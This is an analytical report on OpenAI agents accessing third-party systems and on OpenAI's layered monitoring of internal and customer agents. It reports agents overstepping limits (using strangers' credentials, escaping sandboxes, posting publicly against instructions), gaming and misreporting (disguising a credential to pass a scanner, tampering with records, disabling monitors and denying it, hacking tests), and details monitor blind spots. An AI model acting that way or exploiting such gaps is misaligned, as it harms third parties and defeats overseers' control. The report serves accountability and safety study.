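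The other three Australian cases were less clear-cut:

- **NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research.** The agent used a public crime map that supplies credentials to any visitor's browser, and received configuration data and logs through it.
- **Victorian Department of Health.** Agents used an exposed key to retrieve aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible, since that depends on the access policies of the state's health information agency.
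- **Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.** Agents tried to get round access controls and failed. What they did download appears to have been public.

OpenAI had the agents' records in all of these cases, but in the Victorian case it still could not say whether the access was allowed. To settle that, a lab has to search its own records and then ask the system's owner.

On 29 September the review found another case from June, in which agents had accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical data on bushfires. OpenAI informed the state government and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, after a 48-hour review. The website was the sixth Australian government site to receive a notice. OpenAI had become quicker at disclosing cases, but it had taken around three months to find this one. The Guardian attributed the gap between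 the Medicare and bushfire disclosures to the volume of data. That may explain why OpenAI found cases late, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI waited four weeks to disclose the Medicare case after finding it.

### The wikis

People outside OpenAI found some of the activity themselves. In May, agents working on timed web-search tasks discovered they could write to DseWiki, an obscure German-language wiki about programming. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reported that their environment was supposed to let them read the internet but not post on it. They used the wiki as a message board and continued after its administrator began deleting their pages. Fortune (2026) reported that one agent left a workaround on a backup page for the others.

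The researchers who studied the wiki noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from visitors linked to OpenAI. They concluded that OpenAI's employees had probably learned of it and shut the agents down. The evidence is circumstantial, but the timing is hard to dismiss. If they are right, OpenAI detected and stopped the problem without telling the public, and a larger search of its records would not have addressed that lack of disclosure.

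Reuters later reported that six sets of independent investigators had found more than ten previously undisclosed websites where agents left messages for one another, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*. The agents were cheating on a test in which they were not supposed to post on the web. Some of the sites were wikis two decades old. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* lists others, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site and the personal websites of Polish technology workers. Reuters noted that the agents' posts did not amount to hacking. OpenAI may already have found the sites without disclosing them.

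The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has a more serious complaint. It believes OpenAI's agents made unapproved edits to its wikis and tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool the foundation hosts. It also says the agents' traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

OpenAI told ITPro that it prioritises its review by the type and severity of the impact on third parties. This order is right for the victims, since a government agency whose credentials were stolen needs to hear before a teacher with odd comments on a website. But the harm an incident causes is a poor guide to how much it reveals about the lab's controls. The posts on DseWiki did little damage, yet by June they had shown that agents could get past a restriction, coordinate in public and persist when someone tried to stop them. Agents did all three again in July, with much worse results.

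Outsiders could find the wiki posts because the posts were public, but they could not have seen the Medicare intrusion. Independent researchers are therefore likely to keep finding agent spam and missing break-ins. To learn about break-ins, the public depends on the victim's logs and OpenAI's.

### How far outsiders can check

OpenAI decides which of its records to search, what counts as a case and what to publish about it. In July it said, as The Decoder reported, that agents had used exposed credentials on four accounts at four other services, two of them read-only. Two months later it had notified more than 100 organisations. The July figure came from the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, so much of the increase probably reflects a wider search, but that figure was still far below the full extent of the problem.

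Outsiders have had some access. OpenAI (2026) said in July that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to check its understanding of what the models had done, including the effects on other third parties. OpenAI also let the investigators from METR and Redwood conduct a review, but it set the terms, and the review covered roughly the week of the breach. US state attorneys general asked for much more in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August: all materials on how OpenAI became aware of the intrusion, on its internal review, and on any cases in which its models had used exposed credentials.

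California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges at least 80 incidents and says most had not been public, according to Inc. Russia. In some of them, agents allegedly gained access to employees' personal data. No court has yet tested these allegations. The count of incidents cannot be compared directly with the 100 notices, because one incident may affect several organisations and OpenAI also sends notices in doubtful cases. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says the suit singles out one company for a problem that all major developers share.

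In the same week, OpenAI announced that four outside groups would get access to its internal systems. METR will assess OpenAI's monitoring, focusing on its largest reinforcement learning run, while the other three will study the models' behaviour and OpenAI's own evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their work could reveal much about how OpenAI monitors its agents now, but as ITPro describes the assignments, none includes repeating the search of old records. An outside group could repeat that search on a sample of the records and test whether OpenAI's method finds the wiki posts that others have already documented.

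A lab's report that it found nothing is even harder to check. At the hearing on 6 October, Anthropic said that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. That may well be true, but the committee could not confirm it independently. The result depends on how Anthropic searched and on whether the transcripts are complete and accurate. Arora says that about one in five of the agents in the Hugging Face investigation tried to tamper with their own records. That is well above the 7% of transcripts in which Wijk and colleagues found misrepresented actions, though some of the attempts may have failed.

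In August and September, OpenAI could investigate the events of June only because it had kept the records of its research runs well beyond the 30 days it keeps most customers' API logs.

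## How OpenAI monitors agents inside the company

OpenAI also runs monitors that examine its agents' work within minutes or hours, whereas a search of old records finds an unauthorised action months late. The first of these monitors predates the July breach. OpenAI started with its staff's coding agents in late 2025 and has since extended the monitoring to most training, testing and internal use of its strongest models.

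### The first monitor

When OpenAI described the system publicly in March 2026, it covered only agents that wrote and ran code for the company's employees. Another AI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed the agents' work and was then among OpenAI's most powerful models. It read everything the agent had seen and done, including the tool calls and the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers), and graded the conversation by severity. The monitoring was asynchronous, and OpenAI sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

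According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, the monitor examined tens of millions of transcripts in its first five months. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare problems such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues a hidden plan. About 1,000 conversations reached the moderate level, many because staff were provoking misbehaviour as a test. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, that is about one moderate alert for every 20,000 transcripts.

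Most of the faults OpenAI described were attempts to finish a task by getting around a restriction. Agents disguised commands, called other copies of themselves to do things they were not allowed to do, and tried to upload files to the public internet. The uploads are the most relevant to this report because a file on the public internet usually sits on a third party's server.

OpenAI's main evidence that the monitor worked was that it flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, along with others that nobody had reported. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because employees report only what they notice, and they won't notice conduct that an agent hides well. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledged that its exercise was easier for the monitor than real deployment in several respects.

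When a model reviews agents that run on the same model, it might also not report scheming if the model were scheming. OpenAI's staff accept that this could happen and say they need to watch for it. For now they prefer their strongest models as reviewers, partly because most of the misbehaviour they see is agents trying too hard to complete the task. They also run several different monitors, including older models, over each transcript. That choice seems reasonable while the faults are of this kind, but it would be a poor one if OpenAI had reason to suspect the kind of scheming that the highest severity level is meant to catch.

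In March, OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with the remainder coming from unusual or local set-ups. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, whose staff also investigated the July breach, spent three weeks from 21 July testing the version in use up to that date, with OpenAI's cooperation. In October, OpenAI and the testers reported that around 10% of the Codex traffic the monitor should have covered may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The testers also found ways for an agent to delay or avoid review.

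The two figures describe different months. Both could be right if the 99.9% counted the set-ups connected to the monitor and not how much of each agent's work the monitor read. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one. METR first reported that all were fixed, then corrected this on 29 October. The exercise was a pilot. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published summary, and the testers did not assess any later changes.

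### Judging whole sequences of actions

The agents in the March figures mostly worked on coding jobs for an employee who was waiting for the result. By the summer, OpenAI's staff were also using a model that could work by itself for hours, days or weeks. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reported that the model had misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to it and rebuilt its safeguards.

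One of the incidents reached a third-party system. During an internal evaluation, the model was competing on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's workplace chat app, but the contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and submitted its entry publicly. Earlier models had given up on this step.

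The contest's organisers invite submissions, so they had no obvious reason to object, unlike a stranger whose key an agent uses. But the model went against the instructions of the people it worked for. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. They used the method in a series of later record entries that cite OpenAI's submission, including one from Claude Opus 4.7. A monitor that stopped the agent a few minutes after the upload would have been too late to keep the method private.

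In another case, the model tried to recover competitors' private solutions from the system that ran an evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential and wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

Safety controls for AI assistants typically examine one action at a time and block it, allow it, or ask the user. In this case, the scanner found nothing to block after the disguise, although anyone who read the blocked attempt and the second attempt together would have understood what was going on. OpenAI concluded that monitoring also has to address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

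The company therefore built a monitor that follows a long-running agent's work as a whole. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests. It had found that its models tended to lose track of their instructions over long stretches of work, so it trained the model to remember them better.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, but gave no numbers. It rated everything they missed as low severity. A rerun may not reproduce the original behaviour, since the model's choices are partly random and OpenAI could not rebuild the environments perfectly.

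In one of the missed cases, the model logged in to its user's other machines and then tried unsuccessfully, without a good reason, to log in to other OpenAI employees' machines. This may well be minor inside one company's network, but it would be an attempted intrusion if the machines belonged to another company. A monitor that doesn't flag it internally may therefore be poorly calibrated for actions on third-party systems.

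OpenAI presented the episode as a success for releasing a model gradually and learning from what goes wrong. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi argued that this approach can work if a developer uses each failure to find the underlying problem, but that a developer who only patches one symptom after another is heading for a serious failure later. The timing gives his argument some support, because on the day OpenAI published the post, its responders were finding Hugging Face's credentials among the files of other agents, which had run without any misalignment monitor.

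### Extending the system after July

In August, OpenAI extended monitoring beyond frontier training and its riskier internal deployments. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. After 7 August, it also required monitoring whenever Astra (later released as GPT-6 Astra) used tools, because it had concluded that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

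OpenAI also changed how its staff should handle alerts. It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert indicated a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Under this rule, the responders who let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June would probably have had to stop it.

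By 29 October, when OpenAI published its fullest description of the system, the monitors covered every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. They also covered all internal Codex traffic and most of the work of models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, states that the monitors cover all internal deployments that use tools. OpenAI also monitors some customers' use with a modified version of the system.

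### From probe to human responder

The system described in October has four layers. The early layers are cheap to run and check a lot of activity, while the later ones cost more and check less. A hypothetical case shows how they work together. In an evaluation that allows browsing, a university's server refuses to give an agent a file, and the agent logs in with a key that somebody left in public code.

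The first step uses **activation probes**, small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally as it produces each word or part of a word, instead of the text itself. OpenAI sets them to catch as many problems as possible, even if they raise many false alarms. If the probes have learned to recognise the internal patterns that go with using someone else's credentials, they pass a case of this on to the next step.

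The probes may not have learned to detect this. OpenAI is still testing whether they detect kinds of misalignment they have not seen before, so it also sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic they did not flag. This sample is much more likely to reveal a recurring blind spot than to catch a single break-in. If the probes miss our agent, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being sampled. If they miss 50 agents doing the same thing, the chance of sampling at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The next layer would still have to recognise the problem.

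**A model-based reviewer** then reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool calls, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. This layer is similar to the March monitor. In the example, the reviewer would see the refusal, the discovery of the key and the login if all three were recent enough.

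**An investigative agent** takes over if the reviewer flags the case. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, look up the evaluation's purpose, and run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. This helps it identify false alarms, since an evaluation may have planted the key for the monitored agent to find. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI uses two kinds of investigator. A security investigator looks for incidents that may need someone to step in, such as a sandbox escape. An alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even when it poses no immediate danger.

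For sensitive work, the system then **compares the transcript with outside evidence**: network logs, other records from the machines involved, and information about earlier incidents. It uses this comparison to decide whether to alert a person. Only this layer could reveal whether the agent's script had opened far more connections to the university than the transcript showed, or whether the agent had misrepresented its work. OpenAI also compares alignment reports from many cases to find patterns.

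Some work skips layers. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic bypass the probes and go directly to the reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the "sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that the probes flag so much of this traffic that they would filter out little, or that OpenAI does not trust them to catch enough. Either way, a model reads all of this work, not just a flagged portion. Less sensitive work skips the comparison with network logs, and the security investigator can alert staff directly.

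| Work | Activation probes | Comparison with network logs | When an alert can page a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier reinforcement learning | Skipped | Yes | At any hour |
| Evaluations | Yes | Yes | Apparently working hours only |
| Internal Codex use | Skipped | Yes | Never: paging is off |
| Other monitored work | Yes | Only if sensitive | Working hours only |

The last column shows the weakest part of the system. When paging is on, a high-priority alert typically reaches OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. But false alarms are too common for OpenAI to keep paging on around the clock for everything. If an agent breaks into someone's server on a Friday night, staff might not notice until Monday, unless the agent's work is part of a frontier training run.

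Internal Codex use is a particular concern because these agents have the most opportunity to reach third-party systems, yet they are among those whose alerts don't page anyone. Employees can give them access to the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal systems, whereas OpenAI now believes it should train frontier models with no live internet access. OpenAI said in March that serious cases from its coding agents went to human review within 30 minutes, but it is unclear whether they still do.

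Automatic pausing could make up for some of this. Some critical alerts can already pause an agent's work during an investigation, and OpenAI is building a safeguard that would pause it if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI disclosed in November that a system called the Control Room can cut off a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The system works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research project doesn't have to build its own off switch.

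For frontier training and internal Codex use, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window. A turn can last a long time when the agent works alone. OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes for this work.

### The replay and the September escape

OpenAI has offered two main pieces of evidence that the expanded system works: a reconstruction of the July breach and a live case.

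For the reconstruction, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour of the ExploitGym agents with its new monitors switched on. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first got out of their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the actual incident. OpenAI believes responders would have had "time to interrupt the activity" before the models reached external services, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

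The margin may be larger than 30 hours. According to the dates in OpenAI's August report, about three days passed between the agents' first access to the internet and their entry into Hugging Face's production servers. The 30-hour figure may measure the time to an earlier step, such as the agents' first actions against other companies' systems on 9 July.

The replay shows that the July transcripts contained enough for a monitor to recognise trouble early. It is weaker evidence of how the system would handle the next incident. OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it had already studied closely, and it generally uses recorded incidents to evaluate its monitors. A monitor that performs well on a known case may do worse on one that nobody has described yet, and the July agents were unusually conspicuous.

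The replay also doesn't account for how staff would have responded to the alert. The agents got online shortly after midnight UTC, so the alert would have arrived at around 5:30 p.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. If alerts from evaluations page staff only during working hours, this one could easily have waited until the next morning. By OpenAI's dates, that would still have been early enough to act before the agents took over the application on Modal, but someone would have had to stop the run.

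The September case is better evidence because nobody knew the answer in advance. On 20 September, a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. It was a Sunday, which suggests that paging at all hours works for frontier training. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days while it improved their containment.

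This was a large improvement on July, when 11 days passed between the agents' first access to the internet and the first security alert about them. But the September model had already contacted a third party's system before anyone looked. The case also comes from the kind of work that OpenAI monitors most closely. One success does not show how many escapes the monitors miss, and OpenAI does not give detection rates in its October description.

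OpenAI compares different models as reviewers. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors built on Terra or Luna, two other models in the same series. OpenAI attributes part of the difference to having tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol. To look for further gaps, the company simulates attacks and writes artificial transcripts. It also uses "auditor" agents that keep altering a task until a model misbehaves, then tests whether its safeguards would detect the misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that audited models have used other people's credentials and fabricated records, and acknowledges that the company's monitors may miss misbehaviour in real use.

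### What the monitoring costs

In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for the inference it monitors. Inference means running a finished or partly trained model to produce output, rather than adjusting the model during training. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the figure does not mean OpenAI devotes 20% of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment.

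For example, if a lab's tool-using agents kept 10,000 chips busy, monitoring them would take another 2,000, or one sixth of the total. At $3 per chip per hour, roughly the rate implied by the cost of OpenAI's search of its old records, the monitoring would cost $144,000 a day, or about $53 million a year, compared with $720,000 a day for the agents. If the lab had another 40,000 chips doing work that needs no monitoring, the monitors would use less than 4% of all its chips.

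The layers keep the cost down. If the probes flagged 10% of a batch of 1,000 transcripts, the reviewer would read those 100 plus a random 45 of the remaining 900, instead of all 1,000. Work that skips the probes gets no such saving, which may be one reason OpenAI says the cost varies by workload. The 20% figure is the company's own estimate from August, before it described the system in full, and may have changed.

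Computing power is probably not the tightest constraint on monitoring. OpenAI has enough chips to review all of its internal Codex traffic, but it has not reduced false alarms enough to page anyone when the review flags something. A lab can buy more chips more easily than it can find security staff willing to answer false alarms at night.

### Why a flag does not lower the reward

When a training sample triggers a misalignment monitor, OpenAI keeps the sample in training and leaves its reward unchanged. It seems natural to lower the reward instead, so that reinforcement learning makes the misbehaviour less likely.

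A model can avoid such a penalty by behaving well, or by misbehaving without revealing it in its chain of thought. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns a higher reward, and hidden cheating may earn more than doing a hard task honestly.

The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes research OpenAI published in 2025, in which researchers used an older model, GPT-4o, to monitor the chain of thought of a more capable reasoning model in training. The reasoning model often cheated on coding tasks and wrote things like "Let's hack" in its chain of thought. For instance, when it noticed that the tests checked only whether a function completed successfully, it wrote one that just returned "true". When the researchers penalised such thoughts, the model kept cheating but learned to conceal its intentions, so the monitor lost the evidence it relied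 on.

Leaving the reward unchanged also carries a risk. Suppose an agent in training used a stranger's credential to find a file, as one tried to do in May, then answered correctly but triggered a monitor. Under the current rule, it would keep its full reward, and training would make it slightly more likely to do the same again. OpenAI accepts this risk to keep the reasoning readable.

OpenAI can still act on what the monitors find. It tracks how often they fire during training to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. It can also turn an incident into a new test. These responses probably put some pressure on the model to hide its reasoning, though less than a penalty on each attempt would. If OpenAI kept adjusting its training until the alerts stopped, it could end up favouring models that misbehave without triggering them.

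The rule also fits with asynchronous monitoring. Since the monitor's verdict does not affect the reward, training does not have to wait for it.

### Agents that weaken or evade the monitors

In October, two agents deployed inside OpenAI weakened the company's internal monitoring. Both were doing coding jobs for staff, and neither case involved a third-party system. OpenAI disclosed the cases on 20 October, and The Straits Times published Reuters' account as *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

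On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed automatic safety alerts while fixing a testing system. It had been told not to send Slack messages and interpreted this as covering the alerts too. On 6 October, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not done so. OpenAI placed neither case in its most severe category. It had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

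OpenAI says both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The Slack case could easily be an honest misreading, since a literal-minded employee might make the same mistake. The Astra case is harder to explain that way because the agent gave a false account afterwards, although models also make false statements about their work for more ordinary reasons. OpenAI is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify it. It says it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior".

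Whatever the explanation, both cases exposed a design weakness, because the agents could edit the software that contained the monitor or sent its alerts. OpenAI says it is making monitoring harder for models to disable. A control built into the infrastructure that runs the model, as the Control Room is, should be much harder for a coding agent to remove by accident, and probably on purpose too.

It is less clear what OpenAI can do about models that reveal less in their reasoning. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report released with the model, lists "universal monitoring" of the model's full transcripts, including the chain of thought, among the protections for internal use. But OpenAI acknowledges that its advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought discloses. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect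 mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the system card, describes Astra's problems with monitorability as severe.

The trend continued with the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reports in its system card that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The two models performed similarly on most other alignment tests.

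Evaluation awareness makes tests of the monitors harder to trust. If a model can tell that an attack is simulated, the monitor's success in catching the attack may not carry over to real work. But awareness of a test does not necessarily make a model behave better. In one OpenAI study, models that reasoned a lot about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

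thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects chain-of-thought monitoring to have little value soon, if it has any now, in the cases that matter most. He does allow that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they examine both the reasoning and the actions. This seems closer to the current evidence, since the escape in September did not go unnoticed and OpenAI reports only that the newer model evades monitoring in some tests.

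The loss would be uneven, though. Network records can reveal an escape from an isolated environment even if the agent writes nothing about its plans. They help much less when an agent that is allowed to browse the web logs in with someone else's key, because a monitor often needs evidence of where the agent got the key and what it thought it was doing.

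## How OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra in customers' hands

OpenAI also monitors some of its customers' agents for misalignment. In the first half of September 2026, its guides for GPT-6 Astra users described a system that can stop an agent if the agent may have misread its instructions. This is the clearest known case of misalignment monitoring in external deployment.

Astra's abilities help explain why OpenAI built this monitoring. OpenAI writes in its safety overview of the model that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company therefore strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, whether a user intends them or the model takes them unprompted.

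### What counts as a concern

According to OpenAI, the monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions when an agent accesses or transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. For example, an agent might upload a whole customer file when its user wanted to share a summary, or delete records when asked to tidy a database.

OpenAI's guides do not single out third-party systems, but most of what OpenAI found in its search of old research records would fit under these headings. Logging in with a stranger's key, getting round an access control, or reading a server's internal files can each give an agent access to sensitive data. Agent spam fits less well, because a message on an old wiki reveals nothing sensitive and destroys nothing. The monitor might well not flag it unless the user had told the agent not to post.

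The monitor checks the agent's actions against its user's instructions. If the furniture maker in the earlier example tells its agent to use any key it can find, an agent that uses the timber supplier's key is following instructions, so only misuse monitoring could be expected to flag it.

When monitoring for misuse, OpenAI wants to know which person is behind a request. It recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a safety identifier, a scrambled version of each end user's name or email address. A stable identifier makes it possible to connect one person's harmful requests across many conversations. Misalignment monitoring follows a single conversation, and OpenAI leaves the customer to judge whether the agent went wrong.

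OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-6.2, the next release, cover both deliberate misuse and what the system card, quoted by thezvi, calls "unauthorized actions by models during otherwise legitimate work". But a case can fall between the two. Suppose the furniture maker never mentioned keys, but sees the flag and is happy with what the agent did. That settles whether the agent followed its user's wishes, but the supplier's key is still in use. OpenAI's guides do not describe a step for passing such a case to the people who deal with misuse.

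### Which requests it covers

Monitoring coverage depends on how the customer accesses the model. The Responses API is OpenAI's newer interface for developers, and Chat Completions is the older one.

| How the customer uses the model | Does the system monitor it? | Can it stop the agent automatically? | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with conversation context preserved | Yes | Yes | An error, plus an alert if the customer has set up alerts |
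| Responses API, without preserved context | Yes, according to the developer guide | No | An alert, if the customer has set up alerts |
| Chat Completions API | No, though other safety checks apply | No | Nothing from this system |
| ChatGPT and Codex | Yes, for Astra models | Yes, by pausing or ending the chat | A notice in the product, often with an explanation; alerts for eligible workspaces |

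The second row is less certain than the others. The developer guide lists these requests as monitored, but OpenAI mentions only requests of the first kind when it explains on its help page which API traffic the system monitors. The help page may just be a shorter account. On the same page, OpenAI also limits the system to "Astra models". This seems to include GPT-6.2 Astra but not GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI also rates as critical for cybersecurity.

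The first two rows differ because of when the review happens. On the API, the customer's software sends a request, the model answers with its next step, and the exchange is over. The monitor runs asynchronously, so it will often finish its review after the answer has gone out. OpenAI can then only refuse the agent's next request, and to do that it has to know which request comes from the same agent.

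OpenAI lists three features, any one of which lets it recognise that a new request continues the same conversation as the flagged one. Persisted reasoning carries the model's earlier reasoning into later requests. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open for many exchanges. Compaction shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep working on it.

Without such a link, OpenAI would have to guess which new requests came from the flagged agent. It could compare their text with the flagged conversation, but developers often trim or rewrite the history, and a company may run thousands of agents that all start from the same instructions. OpenAI could also refuse every request from that customer's project, but this would stop all the other agents in the project too, which is a lot of disruption for what may be a false alarm.

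Inside the company, OpenAI avoids the problem by giving each research job an identity. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that a job must get an ID from the Control Room, the system that can halt research workloads, and present it whenever it requests output from a model. If the Control Room fails, it denies all requests. OpenAI can require this of its researchers, but customers write their own software and may have built it long before Astra existed. A developer who switches an old Chat Completions agent to a covered model loses this protection, possibly without realising it.

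### One flagged task, step by step

Suppose the furniture maker's agent runs on Astra through the Responses API with compaction, and its tools run on the company's own computer. The agent finds the supplier's exposed key and writes a tool call containing it. The company's software runs the call, and the price list arrives a second or two later.

Meanwhile, the monitor reads the agent's reasoning and the tool call. OpenAI's guides do not give a review time, so this example assumes one minute. The monitor then finds that the agent may have accessed data its user did not mean it to. By this time, the agent has the price list and may be halfway through the table its user asked for.

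When the software asks the model to continue, the API returns an error with the code "misalignment_policy_violation". The error can arrive partway through an answer, so software that checks for errors only at the beginning could miss it. OpenAI tells developers to preserve the tool calls and other records, and to show the error to whoever is responsible for the task. That person should check any changes the agent has already made.

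The API offers no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped. Even if the alarm was false, the furniture maker must start again in a new conversation, perhaps with clearer instructions.

The company can also receive an alert through a webhook, an automatic message from OpenAI to a server the company operates. It has to set this up separately for each API project. The message contains little more than an alert number, which the company's software uses to retrieve the details. According to OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert*, these consist of:

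- the time, the model, and the identifiers of the request and response
- whether OpenAI registered a block
- one of four categories: potentially unintended data transfer, data access, destructive activity, or "other"
- a reason, which OpenAI derives from the category.

In OpenAI's sample alert, the reason given is "Potentially unintended data access", which restates the category in plain English. The furniture maker would learn that something in one response might have reached the wrong data. The alert would not name the supplier, mention the key, or include what the agent wrote that triggered the alert. To find these details, someone would have to look up the response in the company's own records, if it kept them. OpenAI also warns that its alerts are not a complete audit history.

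For requests in the table's second row, the webhook matters even more because no error will interrupt the agent. If the customer has not set one up, the monitor can flag the agent without anyone at the company finding out. Setting up a webhook does not make automatic stopping available.

People who use ChatGPT or Codex can get a much better explanation. When the system pauses a chat, OpenAI directs the user to "Review findings", which gives a full account of the concern. Users who believe the agent acted safely and as instructed can let it continue if the product offers that option. OpenAI advises users who are unsure to leave the task stopped. The monitor stays on and can pause the same chat again.

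Sometimes the system ends the chat instead. This can happen on mobile, or when the customer has zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI then cannot explain in detail what it detected, and the user cannot resume the chat.

On the API, ZDR changes little about the alert. The reason is blank, but it only restates the category, which apparently remains. The more serious loss is that OpenAI keeps no copy of the transcript. If the supplier complained later, the furniture maker's own records would ordinarily be the only account of what its agent did.

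Larger customers can collect alerts for their staff's use of ChatGPT and Codex, but only the owner of an eligible workspace, not an administrator, can turn this on. Codex alerts go to the workspace if an employee signs in with ChatGPT and to an API project if the employee uses an API key, so a security team that wants all of them has to set up alerts in both places. Personal accounts have no workspace alerts.

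### Who investigates, and who tells the victim

For OpenAI's internal agents, a flag can lead to a review of the whole history by a second AI agent, a comparison with network logs, and an alert to staff. For customers' agents, OpenAI hands the investigation to the customer at the first flag. Its guides do not describe any routine review by its staff or comparison with network logs.

OpenAI also has different ways of stopping research agents and customers' agents. The Control Room can end a single research job. For customers, OpenAI can take down a whole model deployment, according to Raj, but that would presumably interrupt every customer using it, so it makes sense only in an emergency. To stop one misbehaving agent, OpenAI relies on the customer's software to respect the error message.

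OpenAI has good reasons to use a lighter system for customers. The customer knows what it asked for and may not want OpenAI's employees reading its conversations. Customers' work is also far more varied than OpenAI's own, and OpenAI already gets too many false alarms from its internal coding agents to page anyone about them. OpenAI's November post on managing risk says the company depends most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. As models gain broader access in deployment, alignment and system-level controls become more important.

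However, the arrangement works only if the customer can investigate. A bank probably has people who can trace a response identifier through its logs, but a furniture maker with one part-time developer may just restart the task.

It may also limit what OpenAI learns. OpenAI turns internal incidents into new tests, but concedes in its post on measuring alignment that findings from its researchers' work may not generalise to other settings. It partly makes up for this by having models continue real conversations, stripped of identifying details. When the work involves tools, another model simulates the results using a snapshot of the code repository and records of earlier tool calls. This seems well suited to coding, but would be less informative about a third party's server, because the simulator would have to invent the server's response to anything the original agent did not try.

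Either the furniture maker or OpenAI could tell the timber supplier. The furniture maker has the best records and could just phone. But the alert doesn't show that another company is involved, and if the furniture maker works that out, it may prefer not to tell a business partner that its agent used a stolen key. OpenAI has less to lose by telling the supplier, but its staff may never see the case. If the furniture maker used the agent in ChatGPT and let it continue after a pause, OpenAI might even mistake the episode for a false alarm.

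OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about agents in its own research environment, where it had no customer to consult, but its guides to the customer system contain no comparable procedure. The supplier would probably have to discover the login in its own logs. OpenAI could improve this with little effort by adding a step to its instructions for developers, telling them to notify the owner of any third-party system the agent may have entered.

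### The check before dots act

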